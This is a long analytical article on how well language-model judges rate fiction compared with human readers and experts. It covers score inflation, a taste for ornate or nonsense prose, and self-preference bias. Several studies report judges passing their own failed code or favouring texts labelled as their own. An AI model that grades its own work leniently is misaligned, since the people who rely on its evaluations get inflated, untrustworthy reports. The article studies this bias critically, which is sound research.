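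The readers fell into two groups, with literature students in both. One group was mostly lay readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts in mood. The importance scores don't show whether a group liked or disliked a feature, so Marco and colleagues inferred this from the texts each group favored. The AI synopses that lay readers liked had longer, more complex sentences but were easy to read. The human-written stories that critics liked had a less cheerful tone, more variation in mood and less predictable transitions between sentences.

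On this account, each of the conflicting studies can be accurate for its own readers. Business students preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons, literature students in 23%, and critics and other literary professionals in 13% in one dataset and 2% in another.

Unfortunately, the texts changed along with the readers. The business students read 80-word synopses, with human examples from public film databases. The critics read work by the novelist Patricio Pron, and the other professionals read stories from *The New Yorker*. Better human writing could lower the AI's share even if every reader had the same taste. The choice of AI writers matters too. The literature students read work by 12 models, several of them weak, and GPT-4, taken by itself, earned higher average scores than the human writers.

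In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, experts and non-experts disagreed about the same stories. Together with Marco and colleagues' study, this is fairly good evidence that training or experience changes which stories people prefer. Marco and colleagues did not test any judges, so the evidence that judges agree with lay readers comes from Ismayilzada and colleagues' ratings and, more weakly, from the chatbot votes in the Writing Quality Benchmark. Both used models from 2025 or earlier.

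### Judges that match their annotators

Some results are more favorable to judges. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which a writer must change the ending of a very short story after one event in it changes. In one example, a girl's school trip to Paris becomes a fatal plane crash, so the old ending about museums no longer works. Three annotators rated 200 retellings for logic, causal connection, completeness and the presence of a basic narrative structure. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings correlated at 0.44 on average with the median of the three annotators' ratings, while each annotator's ratings correlated at 0.40 on average with the median of the other two.

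The targets differ slightly, since a median of three people is less noisy than a median of two. A rough correction suggests that a fourth annotator much like the others would have reached about 0.43, and a perfect average reader about 0.77. Gemini therefore did respectably, about as well as one more annotator, but fell well short of a perfect average reader. Two smaller models built for evaluation reached only 0.25 and 0.30.

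On a larger set of stories, Gemini gave the human-written endings a higher overall score than those of any model. The three annotators had also ranked human endings first. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar preference for human writing in film plots, where its judge gave human-written plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and AI-written plots 2.02. Those averages come from the judge setup that worked best, and repeated verdicts on the same item agreed only 40% of the time over three runs.

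Both studies asked about plot and logic more than prose. Most readers, whatever their taste, would notice the mistake in a story where a plane crash is followed by a happy day of sightseeing. The annotators Gemini was compared with had also co-written the paper and worked from the same definitions as the judge. Gemini's 0.44 is good evidence that a recent judge can apply explicit criteria to a five-sentence story about as well as a person can, but it is little evidence of whose taste the judge would share in a longer story.

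## What kind of prose do judges over-reward?

A judge over-rewards a kind of prose if it rates that prose further above other writing than readers do. To check this, both must rate the same texts. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected both sets of ratings for 200 short stories in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. Half the stories came from r/WritingPrompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote 20 of the rest, using different prompts from the same forum.

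A group of 115 people supplied 441 sets of ratings, each scoring 11 qualities from 1 to 5. The judge, Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scored each quality in a separate prompt so that a high mark for fluency would not raise the mark for originality. Neither the people nor the judge was told where a story came from.

### Perfect scores for AI stories

The table gives mean ratings for six of the 11 qualities.

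| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People rated the two sets of stories similarly, with the AI stories scoring statistically significantly higher only on elaboration and authenticity. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 criteria. It gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them, including creativity, originality and fluency, so those scores could not separate the best of the five models from the worst.

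The judge and people differed a bit less than the significance tests suggest. People also gave the AI stories higher average scores on 10 of the 11 qualities, all except surprise. The gap on creativity was 0.11 points for people and 0.10 for the judge. The judge's gap was significant because its scores hardly varied, and the gap could not have been much larger because the human-written stories already scored near the top of the scale. Averaged over all 11 qualities, the AI stories led by about 0.40 points with the judge and 0.14 with people, so the judge exaggerated a preference that readers already had, at least in direction.

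The judge's instructions may explain some of its perfect scores. Its prompt defined a 5 as clear, strong and unambiguous evidence of the quality, whereas for people a 5 meant "excellent". A story with one obvious plot twist meets the judge's definition for surprise even if the twist is terrible. Translation may also have affected the human ratings. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, which may have smoothed out differences that an English reader would notice.

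Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the judge ranked the human-written stories in the same order as people did. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. If there were no ties, the judge and readers agreed on the order of about two thirds of story pairs for elaboration and about half for surprise, which is what chance would give.

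These correlations probably understate the agreement, because each story had only about two human ratings. The judge's mean creativity score of 4.90 is also so close to the ceiling that about nine in ten scores must be 5, so its creativity ranking depends on the few stories that scored lower. Neither problem obviously explains why the correlation was so much higher for elaboration than for surprise, unless readers disagree far more about surprise than about detail.

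The word "creative" also seems to mean something different in the two sets of ratings. People's creativity ratings rose with their ratings for novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's scores for creativity were most closely related to elaboration and showed no relation to surprise.

All this evidence comes from one judge, a model Meta released in 2024. It shows that a capable model with a sensible-looking prompt can fail this way, but not how common the failure is.

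### Does predictability explain it?

The judge may favor predictable text. Tutone and colleagues computed each story's perplexity under the judge model and compared it with the judge's scores. Stories with lower perplexity tended to score higher on all 11 qualities. The link was weak for surprise and creativity and moderate for originality and novelty. The originality result is odd, because the judge tended to give higher marks to stories whose words it could predict more easily.

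The link between low perplexity and higher scores is less odd given that typos and muddled sentences, which are common in amateur stories on Reddit, raise perplexity just as bold images do. Pooling the human and AI stories could also create a link by itself, since AI text is usually more predictable and these AI stories got higher scores. Among the AI stories alone, the link disappeared or even reversed slightly, though nearly all their scores were 5, which leaves little variation to correlate with perplexity. Among the human-written stories, low perplexity did tend to go with higher scores.

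*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found the opposite pattern. It compared stories by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, with stories by related models without this training. Seven English and psychology students read 60 pairs of stories written from the same premises. The judge was an ensemble of Llama and Qwen models, including the Llama 3.3 model that Tutone and colleagues used. It scored every story on five qualities, including empathy and engagement, and its choice in each pair was the story with the higher average.

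The ensemble chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. But the reasoning models' stories had higher perplexity under Llama 3.1, one of the judges. If the judges simply favored text they could predict, they should have preferred the other stories.

The gap between 98.3% and 55.2% may make the judge look more extreme than it is. If readers split 55 to 45 in favor of the reasoning model on every pair, a judge that perfectly represented the average reader would choose that model's story every time. Averaging cannot explain the DeepSeek pairs, however. The reasoning model R1 got only 42.9% of the students' votes against its sibling V3, yet the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. The human figure is uncertain (95% interval 27% to 58%), but even 58% is hard to reconcile with the judge's near-unanimous preference for R1.

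Sentence length is a partial explanation. Across the 120 stories, the judge tended to give higher engagement scores to those with shorter average sentences (correlation −0.70). GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than those of GPT-4o, the older model it was paired with. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of about equal length, so something else must explain R1's advantage over V3.

### Literary nonsense

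*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report in The Star from the news agency AFP, describes how Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, tested OpenAI's models on highly unpredictable prose. Heilig began with three deliberately flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked the models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times.

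The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. One included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently gave the nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning on. When Heilig inserted nonsense into an argument, the models sometimes judged the argument more favorably and sometimes less favorably.

The Star gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. The original three sentences also have no literary ambition, and a reader asked to rate their literary quality might well give them a 2. Ranking nonsense above a bare statement about the weather is a less serious mistake than ranking it above good prose would be. Heilig also noticed that after he published a similar test in August 2025, GPT started to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognize them,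 so anyone who repeats the test should write new phrases.

The wording of the question can produce a similar failure in small models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) gave two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, a story and a copy with its text shuffled, and asked which was more creative. Before post-training, the models chose the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. After preference training, Zephyr chose the shuffled one 60% of the time. Most of the other trained versions chose largely by position, regardless of the text. When the question asked for the "better" story instead, the two versions trained only to imitate examples went back to choosing the intact one. The paper's interpretation is that, for one Zephyr version, "creative" had come to mean "unusual", whether or not the text was any good.

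A judge may be able to detect novelty without being able to tell whether it works. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) provides some evidence for this. A language-model judge scored texts for novelty and for what the paper calls pragmaticality, roughly whether an expression makes sense in its context. The novelty scores predicted which text experts preferred, with a one-unit advantage associated with 1.88 times the odds of being chosen. The pragmaticality scores predicted the choices of ordinary chatbot users but not those of experts.

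That is encouraging, because it means judges do not always punish or misread originality. It would also explain why they reward nonsense, since a phrase about a pooling eschaton is novel and its only fault is that it makes no sense. It is harder to say whether GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, still has this weakness. It can surely explain that the phrase means nothing if asked, but a request to rate "literary quality" may lead it to treat obscurity as intentional.

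### An overwritten story

Judges can make a milder version of the same mistake with full stories. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI systems, runs a writing benchmark called Hemingway-bench, in which professional writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons between pairs of AI responses. One user asked for a short story about going from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Surge compares the responses from Gemini 3 Flash and the model then ranked second on EQ-Bench.

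The EQ-Bench favorite used four metaphors in its first five sentences. It also strayed far from the first week of college, giving its narrator a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife. The expert Surge quotes found the metaphors excessive "to the point of parody" and the last paragraph close to gibberish. Several experts compared the two stories, and all preferred Gemini's.

EQ-Bench's automatic grader, based on Claude 3.7, chose the overwritten story even though it rated Gemini's story better at avoiding verbosity, by one plus sign, and at avoiding poetic overload, by two. It favored the overwritten story on the other seven criteria, including avoiding clichés and following instructions, by three to five plus signs each. The total was 28 plus signs to 3 in favor of the overwritten story.

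EQ-Bench's designers included the criteria against ornate prose to prevent this outcome. The criteria did penalize ornate prose, but two small penalties could not offset large bonuses for character, atmosphere and originality. A rubric can give the penalty more weight. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, has its judge penalize an accumulation of metaphors and flourishes even when each one is well made. The largest penalty, 15 to 20 points, is for prose that is overwrought throughout or full of sentences that sound good but mean nothing.

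Surge sells human judgment, so it benefits when automatic graders look bad, and it chose this pair to make its case. It also reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is the low end of its results, not an average. The example shows that the mistake happens, but not how often. EQ-Bench's current standard judge is a later Claude model.

### Do a judge's stated criteria drive its scores?

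Some judges write out their reasoning, which seems to show their taste directly. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 rate 30 texts, ranging from the openings of novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf to posts on the anonymous forum 4chan. In its reasoning, the model praised craft, depth and a distinctive voice, and gave intentional choices more credit than correctness. Competent news writing got about 6 out of 10, while the literary passages mostly got 9 or 10. The news texts had the longest words and sentences by standard readability formulas, so the model was not just rewarding complicated language.

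Moëll then tested whether these criteria affect the scores. He took five famous passages, weakened one feature at a time by hand, and had the model rate each version. To simplify the vocabulary in the opening of *Beloved*, for instance, he changed "124 was spiteful" to "124 was mean". Five runs with DeepSeek R1 and one with a second reasoning model, QwQ, gave these average losses on the 10-point scale.

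| Change to the passage | Loss, DeepSeek R1 | Loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic, neutral voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Sentence structure simplified | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The stated criteria were therefore partly right. Voice and sentence structure, which Moëll treats as a measure of craft, mattered a good deal, but vocabulary did not, although praise for precise word choice was common in the model's reasoning. Anyone relying on the reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated the value of a word like "spiteful".

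The averages also hide large differences between authors. A neutral voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by 0.4. Simpler sentence structure lowered F. Scott Fitzgerald's score by 6.2 points. Moëll reasonably concludes that no single formula describes the model's sensitivity.

Part of the drop in score attributed to losing an author's voice could come from the passage no longer being recognizable as a famous author's work. The model named the author or the work in its reasoning for four of the five literary passages. "124 was mean" is still recognizably Morrison, but a passage of *Mrs Dalloway* in a neutral voice may not be recognizably Woolf. Moëll tried to check this by writing imitations of five authors on new subjects. The imitations averaged 7.8 across five runs, against 9.3 for the originals, but he points out that an imitation of Morrison is also likely to be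 worse than Morrison. No readers rated the altered passages, so people might react the same way.

### Safe prose and ornate prose

In two comparisons, judges chose ornate prose over safe prose. Safe prose is clear, orderly and restrained, while ornate prose is full of features that people associate with literature, such as metaphors, rare words and solemn abstractions. The judges preferred Heilig's pooling eschaton to his man in the rain, and the story with four metaphors in five sentences to Gemini's restrained story. The common complaint that judges like inoffensive writing confuses a taste for safe prose with a taste for ornate prose.

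Perplexity does not distinguish a taste for plain prose from a taste for familiar decoration. "Grief settled over the house like dust" is ornate, but a language model can easily predict "dust". "He sold the piano and kept the stool" is plain, but "stool" is slightly surprising. A story full of stock similes can therefore be both ornate and predictable, so the link between low perplexity and high scores in Tutone and colleagues' data is equally compatible with either taste.

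Some evidence from translation supports the idea that judges favor safe writing. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of meme translation, cites work by Gerrits and colleagues (2026) suggesting that language-model judges may still penalize creative solutions in literary translation. It also cites a finding by Marmonier and colleagues (2026) that automatic quality metrics score literal renderings of idioms higher. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) cites the same work by Gerrits and colleagues for the related point that trained metrics are a weak guide to what people perceive as literary quality. This evidence applies only partly to fiction, because a judge of translation might treat any departure from the original as an error, and a short story has no original to depart from.

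Another Hemingway-bench example shows the EQ-Bench grader favoring tidiness. A distraught mother wanted help with an angry text message to her partner. One model formatted the message like an FAQ, and the grader praised its organization, transitions and varied sentences. The expert preferred the other message, which sounded like a person. The expert also found the language of the FAQ-style message insulting, so "inoffensive" does not describe the grader's choice.

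The same grader thus rewarded metaphors in one case and tidy formatting in another. Both are easy to point to in the text, as is detail, the quality on which Llama 3.3 agreed best with readers. The judge that preferred a model's paragraph to Annie Ernaux's likewise chose the version that stated its meaning outright. On this account, judges over-reward visible signs of quality and undervalue whatever depends on restraint or on whether a sentence makes sense in context.

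This explanation fits the cases better than a taste for safe or ornate prose does, but it is a guess from a few examples, and Moëll's results count against it somewhat. Imagery is among the most visible literary features, yet removing it lowered the famous passages' scores by only half a point. The judges may have scored those passages highly because they recognized them, or perhaps adding metaphors helps a weak story more than removing them hurts a strong one. A better test would be to write plain and ornate versions of unpublished stories, keeping each plot the same, and give both versions to readers and judges.

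### How much of this do readers share?

Human readers share some of these tastes. People in Tutone and colleagues' study also gave slightly higher ratings to text with lower perplexity (correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration). The students who compared stories by reasoning models and their sibling models tended to prefer the one with shorter sentences, much as the judge did. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber* reports that about 2,500 adults rated short stories by human authors or by ChatGPT in the same style, and nearly all of them rated ChatGPT's higher overall. The researchers suggest this is because AI stories are usually clearer and less complex.

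In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts and lay readers chose between human and AI writing and gave their reasons. Lay readers often said that the text they chose flowed well, was better organized or was easier to follow. Experts talked more about the narrator's perspective and inner life. When the AI model worked only from a prompt, experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time and lay readers 44.0%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on high-quality books, experts preferred the AI text 62.2% of the time. The experts had evidently objected to a style that training can change.

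A judge that favors clear, easy prose may therefore be right about the average reader. It is at fault only if it favors such prose too much, as when Llama 3.3 gave AI stories nearly three times the lead that people gave them, or if it favors things readers don't like. The DeepSeek pairs are the most likely example of the second problem, though they come from seven students who barely agreed with one another.

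Human readers may over-reward ornate prose too. Surge AI argues that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) often vote within seconds and reward writing that merely looks impressive. When AFP asked Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher, about Heilig's results, he said it was not clear to him that humans are so different. The easiest way to find out would be to have a few hundred people rate Heilig's sentences.

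## Do judges prefer their own writing?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than it deserves. EQ-Bench's documentation warns of it, and Chakrabarty and colleagues blamed it when a judge chose a model's paragraph over one by Annie Ernaux. Ordinary readers can't have this bias, because they wrote none of the stories they are rating. The bias is hard to measure because a judge's own stories may be better than the others.

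### Bias or merit?

How often a judge picks its own stories shows little about bias unless we also know how often readers pick them. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories, each with one of its own and one by a rival model, and picks its own 75 times. If readers of the same pairs also prefer the judge's story 75 times, there is no sign of bias. If they prefer it only 60 times, the judge favors its own work by 15 percentage points, and if they prefer it 85 times, the judge underrates its own work.

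For fiction, how biased a judge appears toward its own writing depends on which readers it is compared with. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, experts preferred human stories and non-experts preferred AI stories, so a judge that favors its own stories over human ones could look badly biased next to the experts and normal next to the non-experts. A comparison with human stories also can't separate self-preference from a general preference for AI prose. Llama 3.3, the judge in Tutone and colleagues' study, gave perfect creativity scores to stories by two other models, GPT-5.2 and Claude.

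*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared judges' choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena. It measured bias as how often a judge agreed with people who preferred the judge's own answer, minus how often it agreed with people who preferred the other answer. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested.

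However, the same counts show that GPT-4 chose its own answer in 90% of all these pairs and people chose it in 88%. The measure depends on how lopsided the votes are. If every voter had an 88% chance of preferring GPT-4's answer in any pair, a second voter would agree with 88% of the votes for GPT-4 and 12% of the votes against it. The difference, 0.76, would be that voter's "self-preference". In real pairs the chance varies from pair to pair, so a real second voter would score lower, but probably not zero.

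Later researchers have raised similar objections. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Roytburg and colleagues (2026) attribute roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

One way around the problem is to use tasks that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges mark answers against yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria were simple instructions such as "no commas", from a benchmark called IFEval. Others were tests that a piece of code had to pass, from LiveCodeBench. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and computed

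ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

The ratio compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models, so a judge that is equally lenient with every model has a ratio of 1. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed and 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code had failed, for a ratio of 20, by far the most extreme result. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1 on code, mostly between 1.2 and 2.2. On the simple instructions, 11 had ratios above 1, but most of the differences were small enough to be noise.

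No program can check a story this way, so the cleanest measurements of self-preference come from tasks that have little in common with fiction.

### Familiarity, recognition and relatedness

A judge might favor its own text for three main reasons. The first is familiarity. A model usually assigns low perplexity to text it wrote, so if judges favor predictable text, they will tend to favor their own.

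Wataoka and colleagues tested whether judges prefer their own writing because they find it more predictable. Using six open models from the Chatbot Arena data, they grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, and compared each judge's choices with people's. Four of the six favored the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges chose about the same way whether or not the pair included their own answer, which suggests that they favored predictable text whoever wrote it. But the explanation remained untested on GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because its developer does not release the probabilities needed to compute perplexity.

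The second explanation is recognition. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a judge was at identifying its own text, the more it favored that text. This correlation doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggested a simpler mechanism, in which a judge grades an answer by implicitly answering the question itself and comparing the two. Copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so the judge would mark its own answer correct more often, even without recognizing it.

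The third factor is whether the judge is related to the model it is judging. Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges can favor models trained on text the judge generated. Developers often train one model on another's output, and models from the same company usually share data and methods. A related model may therefore have picked up the judge's style, and the judge could favor its text because it is familiar or because the judge mistakes it for its own.

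These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions. If familiarity fully explains the bias, it should vanish when the judge's own text and other text are equally predictable. If recognition explains it, the bias should appear mainly where the judge identifies its own text. If relatedness explains it, the judge should also favor text by related models.

### What the 2026 tests found

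Pombal and colleagues checked the first two predictions with nine open models. To test familiarity, they divided all the answers into quarters by perplexity and recomputed the ratio in the most predictable quarter. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then grouped the judge's own answers by whether it had said yes. They also included HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria ranging from accuracy to tone.

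| Task | Ratio in the most predictable quarter | Ratio when the judge recognized its answer | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Code | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical conversations | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

Familiarity doesn't explain the bias on code, where the ratio was still 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of answers. The ratio of 1.03 for medical conversations is also statistically above 1, but too small to matter much. No bias was left on simple instructions. The test weakens the familiarity explanation without ruling it out, because a quarter is fairly broad and a judge's own answers could still be the most predictable ones within it. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative.

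Recognition predicts leniency better, at least on code. Judges were lenient with code that they identified as their own and stricter than usual with their own code when they failed to identify it. But the causation could run the other way, since a judge that misses a bug may think the code is good and therefore attribute it to itself. Judges were harsh on their own medical answers when they didn't recognize them, and only neutral when they did.

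The results for related models are the hardest to reconcile with any explanation based on the self. On code, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a ratio of 6.0 for its own failures and 8.9 for GPT-5's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 1.71 for its own failures and 1.70 for those of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Llama judges graded medical answers from their own family more harshly than those from unrelated models.

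The forum comment about shared answers fits the code results well. Suppose GPT-5 misreads a programming problem and writes code that fails a test. As the judge, it may misread the problem the same way and conclude that the code passes. A closely related model might make the same mistake. Pombal and colleagues checked whether strong models' errors are harder for every judge to spot. When they compared answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 to between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands, and to zero in the easiest. General difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check doesn't rule out that GPT-5 and related models tend to miss the same errors.

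For fiction, the analogous case is a plot hole that a model misses both when writing a story and when judging it. A model's preference for its own sentences would be a different effect, and ratios from failed code tests provide little evidence about it.

The medical conversations are somewhat closer to fiction because many of the criteria are subjective. No program supplies the right answers, so the standard was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 still had the highest ratio, at 1.54, and gave itself about 4.6 points too many on a 100-point scale. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, gave itself nearly 11 too many. But ratios for the other ten judges ran from 0.71 to 1.12, so subjective criteria evidently don't make every judge favor itself.

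### Are stronger judges fairer?

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks for answers that are equally good, rather than answers that are objectively wrong. Twenty models answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, a general test of assistants. The prompts included text generation (36%), requests for information (34%) and explanations (16%). Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The study counted answers to the same prompt as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

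Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones by other models, with every pair shown in both orders. The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs that did not include its answer. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias, 0.307. It chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, with 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

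The quality of a model's answers had no clear relation to its bias, and models that judged accurately could still be biased. Of the thirteen models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large, six favored themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavored themselves by more than that, and three fell in between. LongCat was the best at picking the better answer and also the most biased.

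On average, the baseline is half the rate at which a judge keeps its choice when the order of the answers changes, because each pair of other models' answers can count in either direction. It therefore corrects for judges that choose by position. Yang and colleagues say that it also removes general preferences for a style or length, but a judge that both writes and prefers long answers would still exceed it, so some of the measured bias may be a preference for a style or length rather than for the judge's own writing. The automatic method for identifying answers of equal quality is also imperfect. Human experts agreed with it about whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

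Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrated its own answers to general prompts in one study, but in the other it passed its own failed code 1.78 times as often as failed code from unrelated models. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model. Yang and colleagues' results don't show whether creative prompts make it worse, because their two sets of figures for separate tasks contradict each other. Gemma 3 27B's bias on text generation is −0.12 in one set and +0.117 in the other.

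### Judges of stories

The most direct evidence on fiction suggests that self-preference is weak. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) compared how judges with different trained characters (sets of dispositions and values) scored the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favored stories by models that shared their character or model family.

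Belonging to the same model family as the author did not help the judge recognize the author's character, which counts against recognition as an important source of bias here. Garg had reason to expect that it would help, because earlier research had found that a model predicts its own behavior better than another model trained on the same data can, so a judge might also have recognized a related author's character more easily. A change in the judge's own character matters more for the average-reader question, because two versions of one judge could give the same story different scores even if neither was related to the story's author.

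Chae and colleagues studied this question without having anyone write a story. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients describing events, styles, characters and settings. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and did so 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another and whether the story would be worth telling.

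Models have recognizable preferences even in this simplified task. A simple classifier identified which model a set came from 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. If judges favor what is familiar, they should have favored their own sets.

At first they seemed to. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores, with Kimi K2.6 ahead by 1.09 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.86. But almost every judge rated Kimi's sets highly, so Kimi was largely right about them. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model,

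score = β₀ + β × (1 if the set is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + judge + selector + set,

where the last three terms allow for harsh judges, models that choose well and sets that are unusually good. After they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, β was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

That is an average across judges, however. When Chae and colleagues let β vary by judge, it had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality scored, so some judges may well favor their own choices while others disfavor theirs. The experiment also deliberately excludes sentences, where a judge's familiarity with its own style would have the most effect. The result supports the narrower conclusion that these ten judges do not, on average, overrate their own taste in story ingredients.

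### What happens when the judge knows the author

The same judges became biased when the prompt named an author. For each judge, Chae and colleagues matched 40 of its own sets with 40 by other models that it had scored about equally. They then presented each set twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

Labelling a text as the judge's own work raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. The text's true source made a difference of 0.02 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. All ten judges gave higher scores to texts labelled as their own. Compared with the scores they gave without labels, six judges raised scores for "your own" and lowered them for "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "your own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "another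 language model".

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals scored from 1 to 10. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Other labels have effects that self-preference cannot explain. Chae and colleagues cite a study by Saraf and colleagues (2025), in which three commercial judges scored blog posts under true and false model names. Labeling a post as Claude's raised its score, and labeling it as Gemini's lowered its score, even when Gemini was the judge. These judges seem to have responded to the reputation of the name.

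In Haverals and Martin's study, the labels that shifted judges' choices shifted them toward the text presented as human. Chae and colleagues also cite Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), who found that judges ranked the label "expert" highest, followed by "human", "LLM" and "unknown".

A judge that knows who wrote each story may favor its own story over another model's and still prefer a human's to both. Llama 3.3 preferred AI stories when the stories were unlabeled, which suggests that this order could easily change without labels. Researchers who report a judge's preference for human or AI fiction have to say whether the judge knew which was which.

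### Disguising the author or changing the judge

Removing the authorship labels is the easiest remedy, and it should eliminate the effects of a name or reputation. This is harder to do when a model revises its own draft, because the conversation may show who wrote it. Removing the labels also leaves the clues to authorship in the text.

Mahbub and Feng (2026) propose disguising the authorship of the text. Chae and colleagues did something similar in their test with research proposals by having Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrite every proposal in a uniform style. That makes sense if the ideas matter most. Rewriting a story would remove much of what the judge is supposed to evaluate, and a judge that prefers Claude's prose would find it in every entry. The choice of plot and setting would also remain, and that was enough for a classifier to identify the source of half of the sets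 of story ingredients.

On the simple instructions, Pombal and colleagues also found much more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they scored each one. They suggest that a judge can recognize its own answer more easily when it sees it next to another model's. Story benchmarks often use such choices to avoid score compression, but this may increase self-preference.

Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won a majority of the five was the winner. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models, but LongCat raised that average with a 69.9% reduction. The average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help, nor did more reasoning effort in Pombal and colleagues'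 tests.

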